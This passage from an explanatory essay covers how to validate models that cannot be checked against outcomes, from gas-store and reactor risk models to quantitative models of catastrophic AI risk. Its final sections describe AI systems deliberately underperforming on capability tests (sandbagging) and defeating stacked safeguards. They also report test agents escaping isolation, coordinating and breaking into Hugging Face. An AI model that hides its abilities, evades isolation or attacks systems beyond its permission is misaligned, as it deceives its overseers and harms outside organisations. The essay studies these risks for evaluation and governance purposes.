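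The corrected score is the right one for judging the physics, or for asking what a given cut in emissions would achieve. But someone planning a sea wall in 1988 needed to know the actual future temperature, which depended partly on politics, so for that purpose the right score is ten out of 17.

The 14 successes are also not independent tests, because all the projections were compared with the same temperature record and many of the models are related. If natural fluctuations had made those decades unusually warm or cool, the results for most of the projections would have changed together. A model can also project average global temperature correctly but be wrong about rainfall in a particular region.

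### Which errors could reviewers have caught?

The three records fail in different places. The entries below are a rough judgement.

| Predictions | Main problem | What reviewers could do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor meltdowns | Uncertainty too narrow; shared causes and human actions hard to model | Say that the uncertainty was too narrow, as the Lewis group did |
| Groundwater levels and flow | Wrong structure and wrong assumptions about pumping | Ask for other conceptual models and new kinds of data |
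| Global temperature | Wrong assumptions about emissions | Ask for several emissions scenarios |

A wrong parameter value does not seem to have been the main problem in any of the three, although sensitivity analyses usually vary parameters. Errors in inputs such as emissions or pumping are the easiest to handle, because modellers can publish results for several possible futures, as Hansen did with three scenarios, and let readers choose among them later. Structural errors are harder to handle, because reviewers have to think of something that the model leaves out.

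Reviewers sometimes spot a flaw in a safety assessment before an accident because they have partial observations that the modellers did not use. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that built the reactor warned in early 1978 that this could uncover the core. The same valve failure and operator response led to the accident at Three Mile Island, another of the company's reactors, in 1979. In 2009, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura told a Japanese government panel that the safety assessment of Fukushima ignored a huge tsunami in 869, which had left sand far inland. Neither warning led to changes before the accidents at Three Mile Island and, in 2011, Fukushima.

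A panel without such evidence would probably have approved the models, so it may be worth collecting maintenance logs and records of near misses from similar systems before convening another panel.

These records include only published predictions whose outcomes arrived within a few decades and were then compared with the predictions, so using them as success rates for models in general would be a mistake. Hausfather and colleagues could use only projections that came with enough information about forcing, which excluded vaguer ones. Predictions about repositories and untested warheads are missing because their outcomes have not arrived.

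The bias could make models look either worse or better than they are. Hydrologists may be more likely to go back to a forecast if something has gone wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 groundwater models are good, and researchers later check 10 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones. Then 75% of the models they check would be bad, although only 50% of all the models are. If modellers preferred to revisit their successes, the record would look too good.

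## What can a model that cannot be validated be used for?

The town council has to decide about the gas store now and can't wait for 300 years of observation. Hodges wrote for people in this position. He calls a model "bad", a deliberately polemical word, if an analyst finds it realistic enough to use even though some data contradict it, part of it is grossly implausible, or the data can neither support nor contradict it. A bad model can have good parts. The gas store model's wind figure comes from ten years of readings, but the model as a whole is bad in this sense because nobody has data on disasters.

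Hodges uses "validation" only for models that people use to predict. For every other use he prefers "evaluation", to avoid weakening the older term. If an army called a simulation "validated" because it trained soldiers well, someone might rely on it to predict a battle. The National Academies also prefer "evaluation" for environmental models, but because "validation" leads people to expect a favourable verdict, while an evaluation can also be negative.

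### Hodges's six uses

Hodges lists six legitimate uses of a bad model. Each needs its own kind of evaluation, and most of these evaluations involve little or no comparison of the whole model with reality.

| Use | Example | What to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | DRIVE, a RAND program, shows where the US Air Force's broken and usable spare parts are | Whether it reads and summarises the data correctly, or whether the data have improved |
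| Running an automatic system | A traffic model controls the signals that let cars onto a motorway | Whether the system works in practice |
| Arguing *a fortiori* | An analyst rejects a weapon that fails even in an easy simulated battle | Whether each step of the argument holds |
| Helping people think | A spreadsheet suggests ways to redistribute supplies in wartime | Whether it contradicts its users' beliefs, and how many good ideas it yields for its cost |
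| Selling an idea | An architect shows investors a scale model | Whether it represents the idea and displays its benefits |
| Training people | A simulator teaches train drivers | Whether the trainees learn to behave as intended |

DRIVE also schedules repairs, using a model of part failures that decades of data contradict. Real parts fail less predictably than the model's. Early results at one Air Force depot nevertheless suggested that the scheduling worked as promised, which is all that matters for this use. But Hodges warns against testing such a system by running it inside its own model. The simulated parts would fail as predictably as the scheduling method assumes, so the test would be as easy as possible.

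Realism can be a disadvantage in training. At certain simulated speeds, the telegraph poles passing a train simulator's side windows seemed to flicker, which distracted the trainees, so some simulators showed a zebra pattern instead.

People can easily go from using a model to sell an idea to using it for prediction. A RAND team wanted to show the US Navy that it could trade spending on transport against spending on spare parts. A crude model is enough to explain that this trade-off exists. But a buyer will then want to know how much money a particular trade would save, and the crude model gives no grounds for believing its prediction.

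### Insight into the model's own assumptions

People who cannot defend a model's predictions often say that it provides insight. Hodges replies that a bad model gives insight only into the assertions built into it. If the council sees that doubling both the leaks and the alarm failures quadruples the gas store's disasters, it has learned only about multiplication, which Hodges calls "arithmetic, not science". But if the result makes the inspector wonder whether one event could cause both a leak and an alarm failure, and she cuts the power to find out, she learns something about the store from testing the alarm.

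When a model's result conflicts with what people believed, the cause is usually an error in the data or the program, or a side effect of turning a vague belief into a precise rule. Hodges cites work at RAND on simple combat models in which a commander withdraws once the enemy's advantage exceeds a fixed ratio. Each rule might seem reasonable by itself, but together they made the outcome extremely sensitive to tiny changes in some inputs. The modellers would have to study real combat to establish that it is chaotic too.

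Hodges illustrates how little a bad model's numbers may add by proposing to hire his 15-year-old nephew to write numbers into blank charts. The researchers would keep any chart for which they could think of a plausible explanation. Hodges thinks this would leave them in the same logical position as if a combat model had produced the numbers, and the nephew would cost less. One could object that only the model's numbers follow from assumptions about combat, but Hodges answers that modellers usually change the model until its output looks reasonable, so it mainly records results that somebody managed to explain. This is less true of the gas-store model, whose numbers have sources that a reader can check. The comparison is a fair warning about any model that its builders have adjusted to please reviewers.

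### Rejecting a design *a fortiori*

A RAND researcher defended the combat simulation JANUS with an *a fortiori* ("with even stronger reason") argument. New weapons work exactly as advertised in JANUS but face harder conditions in real combat, so an exotic weapon that does badly in the simulation would do worse in a war. The researcher could therefore use JANUS to reject weapons, but not to show that a weapon was worth buying.

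Hodges divides the argument into three parts:

1. If the model were true, a certain policy would be the best.
2. The model marks a boundary of the real situation.
3. Wherever reality differs from the model, the difference favours that policy even more.

Suppose the owner of the gas store proposes an identical store in a second town, which tolerates at most one disaster in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. If the model were true, the disaster rate would be 0.001 a year, ten times the limit, and the town should refuse. This step requires only correct arithmetic.

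The second step is the claim that the real rate is at least 0.001. The model leaves out power cuts that silence the alarm and lorries that crash into the tank, and both can only add disasters. If the model omits nothing else and its three numbers are not too high, this claim is true. The third step then follows, because a rate above 0.001 is even further over the limit, so the town can reject the design without knowing how often the power fails.

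The three numbers deserve a closer look, because they could be too high. Three leaks in 30 years are compatible with a rate as low as 0.02 a year, and five alarm failures in 100 tests with a failure rate as low as 1.6%. Either change alone leaves the store over the limit, at 0.0002 or 0.00032 disasters a year. Both together give

0.02 × 0.016 × 0.20 = 0.000064,

which is below it. It would take bad luck for both figures to be so far off, but the town should know that its refusal depends on this not having happened.

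The same model could not be used to approve a design. Suppose the owner offers an alarm that fails in only 0.05% of leaks. The model now gives 0.1 × 0.0005 × 0.20 = 0.00001, a tenth of the limit. But if power cuts cause a fifth of the leaks and disable this alarm too, the real rate is about 0.004, or 40 times the limit. Approval would need a model that errs by overestimating the rate. One could assume that the alarm never works and the wind always blows towards the town, but then every leak is a disaster, the rate is 0.1 a year, and no store that leaks once a decade could be approved.

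The argument for refusal fails if the model omits a factor that reduces the risk. Suppose staff who smell gas close the valve by hand in 95% of the leaks in which the alarm is silent. Without power cuts, the rate falls to 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, half the limit. With power cuts causing a fifth of the leaks, it is 0.0048 × 0.05 = 0.00024, which is over the limit again. The town now has to estimate the size of the omissions as well as their direction, which the *a fortiori* argument was supposed to avoid.

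Modellers may not notice such a factor, because leaving something out feels cautious. Davis (2010), in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S* (modelling and simulation), criticises US military models of the Cold War for omitting leadership, determination and other qualities that are hard to measure. Users of those models sometimes defended the omissions as conservative. Davis points out that omitting a factor amounts to setting it to zero, or to one if it is a multiplier, which is usually wrong. The gas-store model does not include staff who could smell the gas, so it assumes that nobody ever does.

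The more complicated a model is, the harder it is to check which way each omission and uncertain number biases the results. Hodges therefore suspects that small models are best for *a fortiori* arguments.

### Many runs instead of one forecast

If nobody knows which model is right, an analyst can use more than one. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, distinguishes predictive models, which experiments or past data can validate, from exploratory ones. Each run of an exploratory model is an experiment on the model, showing what would follow if its assumptions were true. The analyst does many runs with different plausible assumptions and looks for conclusions that hold in every run.

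Bankes thinks much of the trouble with policy models comes from building them as if they could predict. When people cannot check a model's predictions, they tend to judge the model by how much it includes, so modelers keep adding to it. He imagines a combat simulation with several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs, which its owners abandon because nobody can understand or revise it. He would start from the question and build several small models, adding detail only where it affects the answer.

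A team cannot run every plausible model, so it has to choose which ones to run. Bankes suggests searching for the cases that matter to the decision, such as the worst ones, those in which spending money makes a difference, and those that could help distinguish rival models. Testing only the ends of each input's range is not enough if the output can jump between them. A single plausible case may be enough to refute a claim that something could never happen.

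For the gas store, the council could explore the choice between the better alarm, which fails half as often in ordinary leaks, and the battery, which keeps the present alarm working during power cuts. The table shows the expected number of disasters in 1,000 years under six sets of assumptions. Gas still leaks 0.1 times a year, and the wind blows towards the town 20% of the time, independently of everything else.

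| Share of leaks caused by power cuts | Present alarm's failure rate in ordinary leaks | Disasters with the better alarm | Disasters with the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 5% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 5% | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| 0% | 20% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 20% | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 20% | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Each purchase prevents more disasters in three of the six cases, so neither is always better. But if the council would be satisfied with at most one disaster in 200 years, or five in 1,000, the battery meets that standard in all six cases and the better alarm in five. A paper quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) calls this way of choosing "robust satisficing", which means deciding what outcome would be good enough and then picking the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

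The runs also help the council decide what to investigate. The leak rate and the wind multiply both columns equally, so they cannot change which purchase prevents more disasters. That choice depends on the alarm's failure rate and the share of leaks caused by power cuts. If the alarm fails in 5% of ordinary leaks, the battery is better as soon as power cuts cause more than about 2.6% of leaks. The store's log could hardly show whether they do, because even if power cuts caused a fifth of all leaks, there would be a 51% chance that they caused none of the three in the log.

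### Bigelow and Davis's criteria

Bigelow and Davis (2003) wrote *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* for military planners at RAND's Air Force research division. The paper sets out what a model should offer when its structure or data are uncertain, "even massively uncertain".

They want the model to be understandable to people who know the subject. Its builders should be able to tell a coherent story about what causes what, in a long version for analysts and a short one for senior decision-makers. *Broad and Selectively Deep* (Davis, 2023) still recommends communicating results through a relatively simple model and a story, backed by more detailed models. A story helps an expert notice a missing cause, as the firefighter did with the heavy gas. But people also find detailed stories more believable than they should, so a good explanation justifies examining a model further but not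 accepting it.

The model should also keep its uncertainty visible. In *Exploratory Analysis*, Davis complains that modellers too often suppress uncertainty, for example by replacing random effects with an average. Bigelow and Davis recommend varying all the uncertain inputs together rather than one at a time. They also recommend using a family of models that differ in detail and viewpoint to calibrate one another.

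Finally, they would qualify the verdict, for example as "valid for exploratory analysis", adding "subject to the principal assumptions" if necessary. Hodges would presumably call this an evaluation. The choice of word matters because a busy reader may remember only "valid". But a planner whose regulations require a "valid" model can't submit one that is merely useful.

The original gas-store model does not meet all of these criteria. It is easy to explain, but its three numbers are fixed. Adding the share of leaks caused by power cuts, and letting that share vary, makes the model suitable for comparing the battery with the better alarm and requires no new data on disasters.

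### Who chooses the range?

The battery did well in the table partly because the table only included alarm failure rates up to 20%. If the inspector had found 20 failures in 100 tests, the true rate could be as high as 29%, so a colleague might reasonably ask for three more cases at 30%. With the battery, there would be six disasters in 1,000 years in each of these cases, too many to meet the council's target. The better alarm would miss the target only if power cuts caused 20% of leaks. Over all nine cases, the better alarm succeeds in seven and the battery in six, so the recommendation changes to the better alarm.

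These counts aren't probabilities either, because someone who preferred the battery could improve its score by adding ten cases with failure rates near 5%, without learning anything about the store.

*Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) accepts that such choices are the central problem, and proposes validating the research strategy instead of the model. Reviewers would examine which models the analysts considered, how they sampled them, and how they drew conclusions from the runs. This still requires judgement, but it gives critics something specific to challenge. For example, an engineer who has never seen a disaster can still explain why 20% is too low a ceiling for a twenty-year-old alarm.

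### Runs that share a mistake

A million runs can all leave out the same thing, as the original gas-store model left out the power supply.

Bankes allows for this by exploring different models as well as different numbers, and *Diagnostic Modeling Overview and Perspectives* also includes alternative structures among the assumptions to examine. These approaches work only for structures that somebody has thought of. To find others, Davis recommends computer programs that generate possibilities whether or not they seem sensible, and games in which people play the adversary, because people are still good at imagining how things could go wrong.

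He reports that in one of his own projects, a simulation produced a massive number of possible futures. He concluded that creative analysts had already foreseen most of the substantive possibilities, though a valuable few were new. In another project, a program that combined options "mindlessly" found important ones that his team had missed. So the method can widen the range of possibilities analysts consider, but two projects described by one of their participants are weak evidence of how often it does, or of how much remains undiscovered.

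Davis also recalls that he and a colleague built alternative models of Saddam Hussein's reasoning. In 1990, US intelligence was so confident in its picture of him that it discounted an invasion of Kuwait. One of the alternative models turned out to be right about the invasion and his later behaviour. This is weaker evidence for that model than it sounds, because a set that includes both a model in which Hussein invades and one in which he does not is bound to contain one that fits. Davis says the aim was to make planners prepare for more than one possibility, rather than to predict correctly. For that purpose, the set only had to include the invasion.

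### Conditional results quoted as forecasts

An exploratory result shows what follows if certain assumptions hold, but people easily forget that it is conditional. Davis describes how US defence planning long relied on a few detailed scenarios. Policymakers called them illustrative, but their organisations treated them as statements of what the armed forces required. In the 1980s, planners for the Persian Gulf concentrated so heavily on a Soviet attack that they were unprepared for the more credible threat from Iraq.

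Sometimes analysts have a motive to drop the condition. A RAND manager defended using a model to produce a specific number, such as the ratio of American to Soviet cuts in an arms treaty, if nobody would accept the number otherwise. He thought this did no harm as long as the analysts had satisfied themselves by other means that the number was right. Hodges objects that it hides where the number comes from.

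One remedy is to control how a model is used, as well as the model itself. Davis (1992), in *Generalizing Concepts and Methods of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, proposes that those who approve a model for a study should also specify which kinds of conclusions the analysts may draw from it and which sensitivity analyses they must present. The approval would apply to the plan for using the model, including the people who carry it out. This can restrain the analysts, but not a journalist or politician who reads the study later.

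Bankes would have modellers deliver an argument and use the computer like a blackboard, to work the argument out. They would not expect the computer's output to persuade anyone by itself, and the final report might not mention a model. For the gas store, the report to the council could state that if the alarm fails in no more than 25% of leaks when it has power, and if the figures for leaks and wind are right, the battery will keep disasters to at most one in 200 years, however many leaks power cuts cause. Staff can use ordinary tests to check whether the alarm meets its condition, but not to check a forecast of one disaster in 250 years.

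## How are models of catastrophic AI risk validated?

An AI company has to decide whether to release a new system before anyone knows what harm it could do. Developers typically test what a system can do and add safeguards if its capabilities cross a threshold. These tests don't show how likely harm is or how much the safeguards reduce it. A few groups have therefore begun to build risk models, which trace how a capability could lead to harm and estimate each step. Nobody can compare these models with AI catastrophes, because none has happened.

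### From a test score to a damage figure

SaferAI's method, which Murray and colleagues published in December 2025, is a useful example because the team has also applied it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used it to model nine kinds of cyberattack. The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
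2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these factors for a world without AI, which gives the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its score on a standard test.
5. Estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score. The increase in risk is called uplift.
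6. Combine the estimates into a range for the yearly damage.

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack 20 small companies a year, 4% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. (These figures are invented.) The baseline is

50 × 20 × 0.04 × $500,000 = $20 million a year.

Now suppose experts think an AI system would raise the four factors to 60 groups, 30 attacks, 6% and $600,000. The damage becomes $64.8 million. No factor has risen by more than half, but the total has more than tripled. Errors multiply in the same way, so if each of the four new estimates were 50% too high, the total would be about five times the true value.

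Experts give ranges as well as best guesses, so the last step uses Monte Carlo simulation. The program picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. It repeats this many times, and the results form a distribution.

This distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the factors in the model, but it doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. Modellers can add a "leak" term for routes to harm that they have not listed. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they may have missed some routes. The gas-store model likewise makes no allowance for the lorry.

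The factors may also depend on one another. More criminals will presumably attempt an attack that is more likely to succeed, but the method does not link the two. Suppose each group attacks once, and there are equally likely to be 20 groups with a 2% chance of success or 80 groups with a 6% chance. Multiplying the average number of groups (50) by the average chance of success (4%) gives 2 expected successes. The correct figure is (0.4 + 4.8) / 2 = 2.6, which is 30% higher.

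### What the cyber models were checked against

Only part of the method rests on data. The division below is a rough judgement.

| Step | Main basis | Check in the cyber application |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing scenarios | Judgement, guided by past attacks | Several rounds with four cybersecurity experts |
| Breaking them down | Judgement, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics | Expert review of each model |
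| Baseline | Historical rates and case studies, with judgement to fill gaps | One expert reviewed each model |
| Indicators | Test scores, with judgement about their relevance | An expert ranked some test tasks by difficulty |
| AI uplift | Judgement | Comparison of human and simulated experts on one model; one expert reviewed the simulated experts' estimates |
| Aggregation | Arithmetic | None needed beyond verification |

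The baseline has the best evidence, because police, insurers and security companies have recorded many real attacks. Even there, the team typically accepted whatever changes the reviewer suggested, so some figures may rest on one person's opinion. (The reviewer who spotted three falsified estimates was checking figures of this kind.)

The team used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as the indicators. Neither tests whether an AI system can deceive people, although one of the nine scenarios is a phishing attack, in which criminals trick someone into giving them access or money. The team assumed that a system's score on the hacking tasks also indicates its other skills.

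The uplift estimates are the weakest part. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to participate. The nine estimated uplift for only one model, of ransomware attacks on small companies. Even this model required up to 50 estimates from each expert, because it has ten factors and five levels of AI capability. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of capability.

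The team also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges. The team points out that this check measures coherence and that all nine experts could still be far from the truth.

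To get estimates for the other models, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, its probabilities differed from those of the human experts by 6% on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower, and the estimated increases in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

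If two estimates differ by a factor of ten, at least one is off by a factor of √10 (about 3.2) or more, but comparing them can't show which. The language model also sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, even though its instructions stated that the system could solve all the easier ones too. This counts against the simulated experts, because the effect has the wrong sign, an error Kleijnen wanted analysts to look for.

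In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the risk. The team had selected only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so this proportion can't be assumed to hold for cybercrime in general. The team calls its results illustrative and does not recommend using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Bands instead of numbers, and networks instead of chains

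*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes a method that starts from the AI system rather than from a list of attacks. Assessors consider how the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects and what it has access to could each lead to harm, whether because the system fails or because it does something too well. They also work backwards from possible harms, such as a long power cut, to their possible causes. This search may find unprecedented scenarios that a method guided by past attacks could easily miss.

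Assessors then choose one of six severity bands for each scenario, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a likelihood band. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. But the uncertainty grows quickly when a scenario has several steps. If three steps each have a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of all three is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

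The method also requires a record similar to the traceability table for the gas store, with a note of how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. If assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate, to avoid understating the risk. In 2025, the tool for applying the method was a spreadsheet in its first user tests.

Modellers can also use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that some of its authors had proposed for deciding whether AI-enabled cyberattacks have crossed a threshold that could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. Unlike a simple chain of steps, the network can include defences that affect several steps at once.

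Bayesian networks can require many estimates. An event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities unless the modellers simplify. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but they need fewer because experts estimate the chance of each step given only the previous step and the AI system's test score. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to model attackers and defenders who respond to each other.

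### What 22 experts proposed in place of a track record

Jackson and colleagues also report on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Jackson and colleagues count validation among the field's least developed parts, even though they include people who developed all three approaches and so have an interest in the field's success.

Modellers can't test their predictions against past events, because there have been no AI catastrophes and there is little documentation of near misses. Records of ordinary cyberattacks are poor too. Sources differ widely in how much damage they report, and databases of software flaws typically do not record whether attackers used AI.

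#### Checks inside the model

Participants suggested measuring a model's internal quality instead. One measure is sensitivity. If the output barely changes when an input varies widely, an error in that input matters less. Another is the stability of Shapley values, which divide a change in the output among the inputs.

Suppose leaks and alarm failures at the gas store both double, so that disasters rise from one to four in 1,000 years. Doubling either input first adds one disaster, and doubling the other then adds two more. Each input's Shapley value, its average contribution over the two orders, is 1.5. If the inputs keep the same ranking when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least coherent.

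A coherent model can still be wrong. For example, the original gas-store model would pass both checks even though it omits the power supply. Jackson and colleagues accept that these measures don't show whether a model represents the real risk.

#### Trials of single steps

Testing part of a model can supply some evidence from outside it. In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same task, but let only one group use an AI system. Modellers can then compare the difference in the groups' performance with the uplift they assumed for the corresponding step of their model.

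Suppose a risk model assumes that AI raises novices' chance of completing a step from 10% to 30%. In a trial with 50 people in each group, five succeed without AI and nine with it, a difference of 8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about −5 to 21 points, so the trial is compatible with the 20-point increase the model assumes and also with no increase. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 4 to 12 points, and the modellers would have to lower their estimate.

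Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before such studies begin, which would prevent them from explaining away a bad result. Even a correct prediction would concern only one step, performed by volunteers. The study could not show how many criminals would attempt that step or how their victims would respond.

Real attacks could provide another test. One of SaferAI's models predicts that ransomware groups will carry out substantially more attacks of a certain kind once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies should be able to detect such an increase. But AI systems keep improving while attacks change for other reasons, so it would be hard to prove that AI caused the increase.

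*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring the risks of an AI system while it runs, recommends separate tests of how well the monitor predicts the system's visible behaviour and how well it estimates the hidden risks. A monitor could do well on the first test and fail the second, just as a model of the gas store could predict every ordinary working day and be wrong about disasters.

#### Keeping assumptions up to date

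Workshop participants considered it more feasible to track a model's assumptions. Modellers would keep a traceability table and watch for evidence that contradicts its entries. This evidence could come from incident databases, reports on criminal groups or logs of how people use AI systems.

The participants didn't agree on how often to update a model, but most thought that certain events should trigger an update, as well as regular updates on a schedule. One such event is the release of a much more capable AI system. By that rule, the cyber models are already due for revision, because they treat test scores from October 2025 as the state of the art and developers have since released much more capable systems.

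#### What the workshop left open

The participants did not settle what standard of validation is achievable and enough to justify using a model. They also left open which kind of diagram suits each risk, how many scenarios are enough, and whether good general forecasters can estimate technical steps in a cyberattack.

They also disagreed about using language models to simulate experts. Some wanted to find out whether the models could replace scarce human experts, while others doubted that anyone had shown the models to be accurate. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI systems to estimate the risk from AI systems is somewhat circular.

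The participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models of each risk. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence should rise when models with different assumptions give similar results. But teams that use the same crime statistics and test scores may get similar results because they share an error. It may be safer to rely on agreement about how safeguards rank. If two models give different estimates of the total damage, but the same safeguard prevents more of it in both, a company can choose that safeguard without knowing the total. The models could still share an error about the ranking.

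### Misuse has a baseline and loss of control does not

Criminals attacked companies long before they had AI, so a modeller can look up how often this happened and ask experts only how AI would change the rate. This baseline is getting harder to find because recent records include a growing number of attacks that used AI without anyone noticing, and older records predate changes in companies' defences.

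For biological weapons, the evidence is mostly the absence of attacks. Murray and colleagues note that this sets an upper limit on the risk. The limit may not be very low. For example, 20 years without a certain kind of attack would rule out, at the 95% confidence level, only rates above about one attack in seven years, and only for attackers without capable AI.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is no pre-AI rate for experts to start from and adjust, because loss of control cannot happen without AI. Modellers of cyberattacks can use a catalogue of attack steps that security researchers have compiled from real cases, but there is no established equivalent for loss of control. SaferAI thinks its method would still work because such events also have an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. Those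 features may be enough to draw the diagram, but the numbers would come almost entirely from judgement.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is also riskier in models of AI risk. Suppose an AI system must get past three safeguards and has a 10% chance of defeating each. If the chances are independent, the probability of defeating all three is 0.1%. But a system capable enough to defeat one safeguard may well be able to defeat the others. This is a common-cause failure, like a power cut that starts a leak and disables the alarm. In the worst case, the probability is 10%, a hundred times higher.

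Test scores could also understate what a system can do, because testers may fail to bring out all its abilities or the system may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues warn that such failures would cause modellers to underestimate every risk that depends on the scores. This is especially a problem for models of loss of control, because a system that hides its abilities is one of the dangers modellers are trying to anticipate.

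### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Before the breach, anyone modelling loss of control would have had to guess whether agents under test could get around their isolation, coordinate without permission and break into another organisation. Agents were observed doing all three in the breach, so any model that treated these steps as practically impossible for current systems was wrong.

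The incident also bears on an assumption in SaferAI's method. Human attackers carry out all nine of its cyber scenarios. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues mentioned AI agents as a possible new kind of attacker but thought that leaving out such novel scenarios might be justified, because they would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. The breach came seven months later. They may still be right, because one incident can be a small part of the total damage from cyberattacks, but a team that tracked its assumptions would now have to review this one.

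Modellers cannot calculate a frequency from the breach alone, even for the steps that happened. They would also need to know how many comparable tests had taken place without a breach, and whether anyone would have noticed a breach in those tests. The 700 agents are closer to one observation than to 700 because they worked in the same test and communicated with one another. The three reactors that a single tsunami disabled at Fukushima are similarly closer to one event than to three.

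The breach is even less informative about catastrophe. Suppose a model has five steps, each with a probability of 10%, which gives a combined probability of 1 in 100,000. If the breach showed that the first two steps were certain, which is more than one event can show, the combined probability would rise to 1 in 1,000. That figure would still depend on guesses about three steps that nobody has observed. If each guess were three times too low, the true probability would be 27 in 1,000.

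OpenAI and other developers have presumably also changed how they isolate their agents. The breach is good evidence about the safeguards in place in July 2026, but a modeller would have to test the current ones to assess them.

### What the rules require

Developers of the most advanced models who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to modelling and estimating systemic risks. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without saying what these are, and researchers have not reached a consensus. A developer could therefore choose exact probabilities, coarse bands or a Bayesian network, and a regulator would have no agreed standard for judging the choice.

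California's law on advanced AI, signed in September 2025, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results. It covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. These figures set a threshold for how bad an outcome has to be, but not for how improbable it must be before a developer may go ahead. By contrast, the US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

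The workshop participants wanted independent organisations to evaluate risk models. Some thought that developers should have to supply at least a baseline model, which outsiders could then check, challenge or extend with their own information. They also agreed with the principle behind Brade's standard of independence, that an organisation should not audit a developer it also sells services to.

Outside reviewers need to see the model, but a detailed model of an attack could help an attacker. Participants therefore favoured giving general results to the public and the details only to trusted technical bodies. This is a reasonable compromise, but most readers of a published risk figure will have to trust someone else's check of the assumptions behind it.

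### Numbers and false precision

Murray and colleagues defend numerical estimates because such estimates can be proved wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the damage doesn't rise, the modellers have to explain why. A report that AI will increase damage "significantly" is much harder to refute. Numerical estimates also make it easier to see where experts disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may discover that one expects 100 attacks a year and the other 10,000.

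Critics fear that numbers will make guesses look like measurements. Workshop participants were sceptical of detailed models because dividing a risk into more steps can make the result look more exact when it rests on the same poor evidence. SaferAI's own comparison supports this concern. If a regulator allowed a yearly increase in damage of up to $1 billion, and human experts estimated the increase at $2 billion while simulated experts estimated it at $0.2 billion, the decision would depend on which group of experts the modellers had asked.

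Both sides have a point, because they have different uses in mind. A range of estimates is enough to decide which step to study next, or to register a prediction before a trial. A regulator approving an AI system because its risk is below a threshold would need an estimate that is unlikely to be too low. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may give only a lower limit on the risk, because they leave out some of the possible scenarios.

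A lower limit on the risk can still justify refusing approval, because if the lower limit is too high, the actual risk is too. The second town used the same argument to reject the gas store. But the estimates for the listed scenarios could be much too high, given that estimators disagree by a factor of ten.

The "Dark Speculation" proposal tries to get better estimates by separating the people who write scenarios from those who assign probabilities to them. Writers who don't have to defend a probability may be more willing to describe something unprecedented, such as an attack by AI agents, and people who didn't invent a story may find it easier to call it unlikely. SaferAI's method already separates these roles in part. Outside experts estimated the uplift in the ransomware scenario, but the team that wrote the scenarios also produced the baseline figures.

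The estimators still have to read the scenarios, so they may commit the conjunction fallacy. Organisers could test for this without waiting for an outcome by giving half of the estimators the full scenario and the other half only its final event, for example "an AI system disables a national power grid". If the first group's average probability is higher, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the details have probably misled the first group.

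## How are forecasts and simulations of advanced AI validated?

Anyone who models the damage from a future AI system must also assume an arrival date for it. Forecasts of that date are a little easier to check than models of catastrophe, because researchers regularly measure how AI systems are improving.

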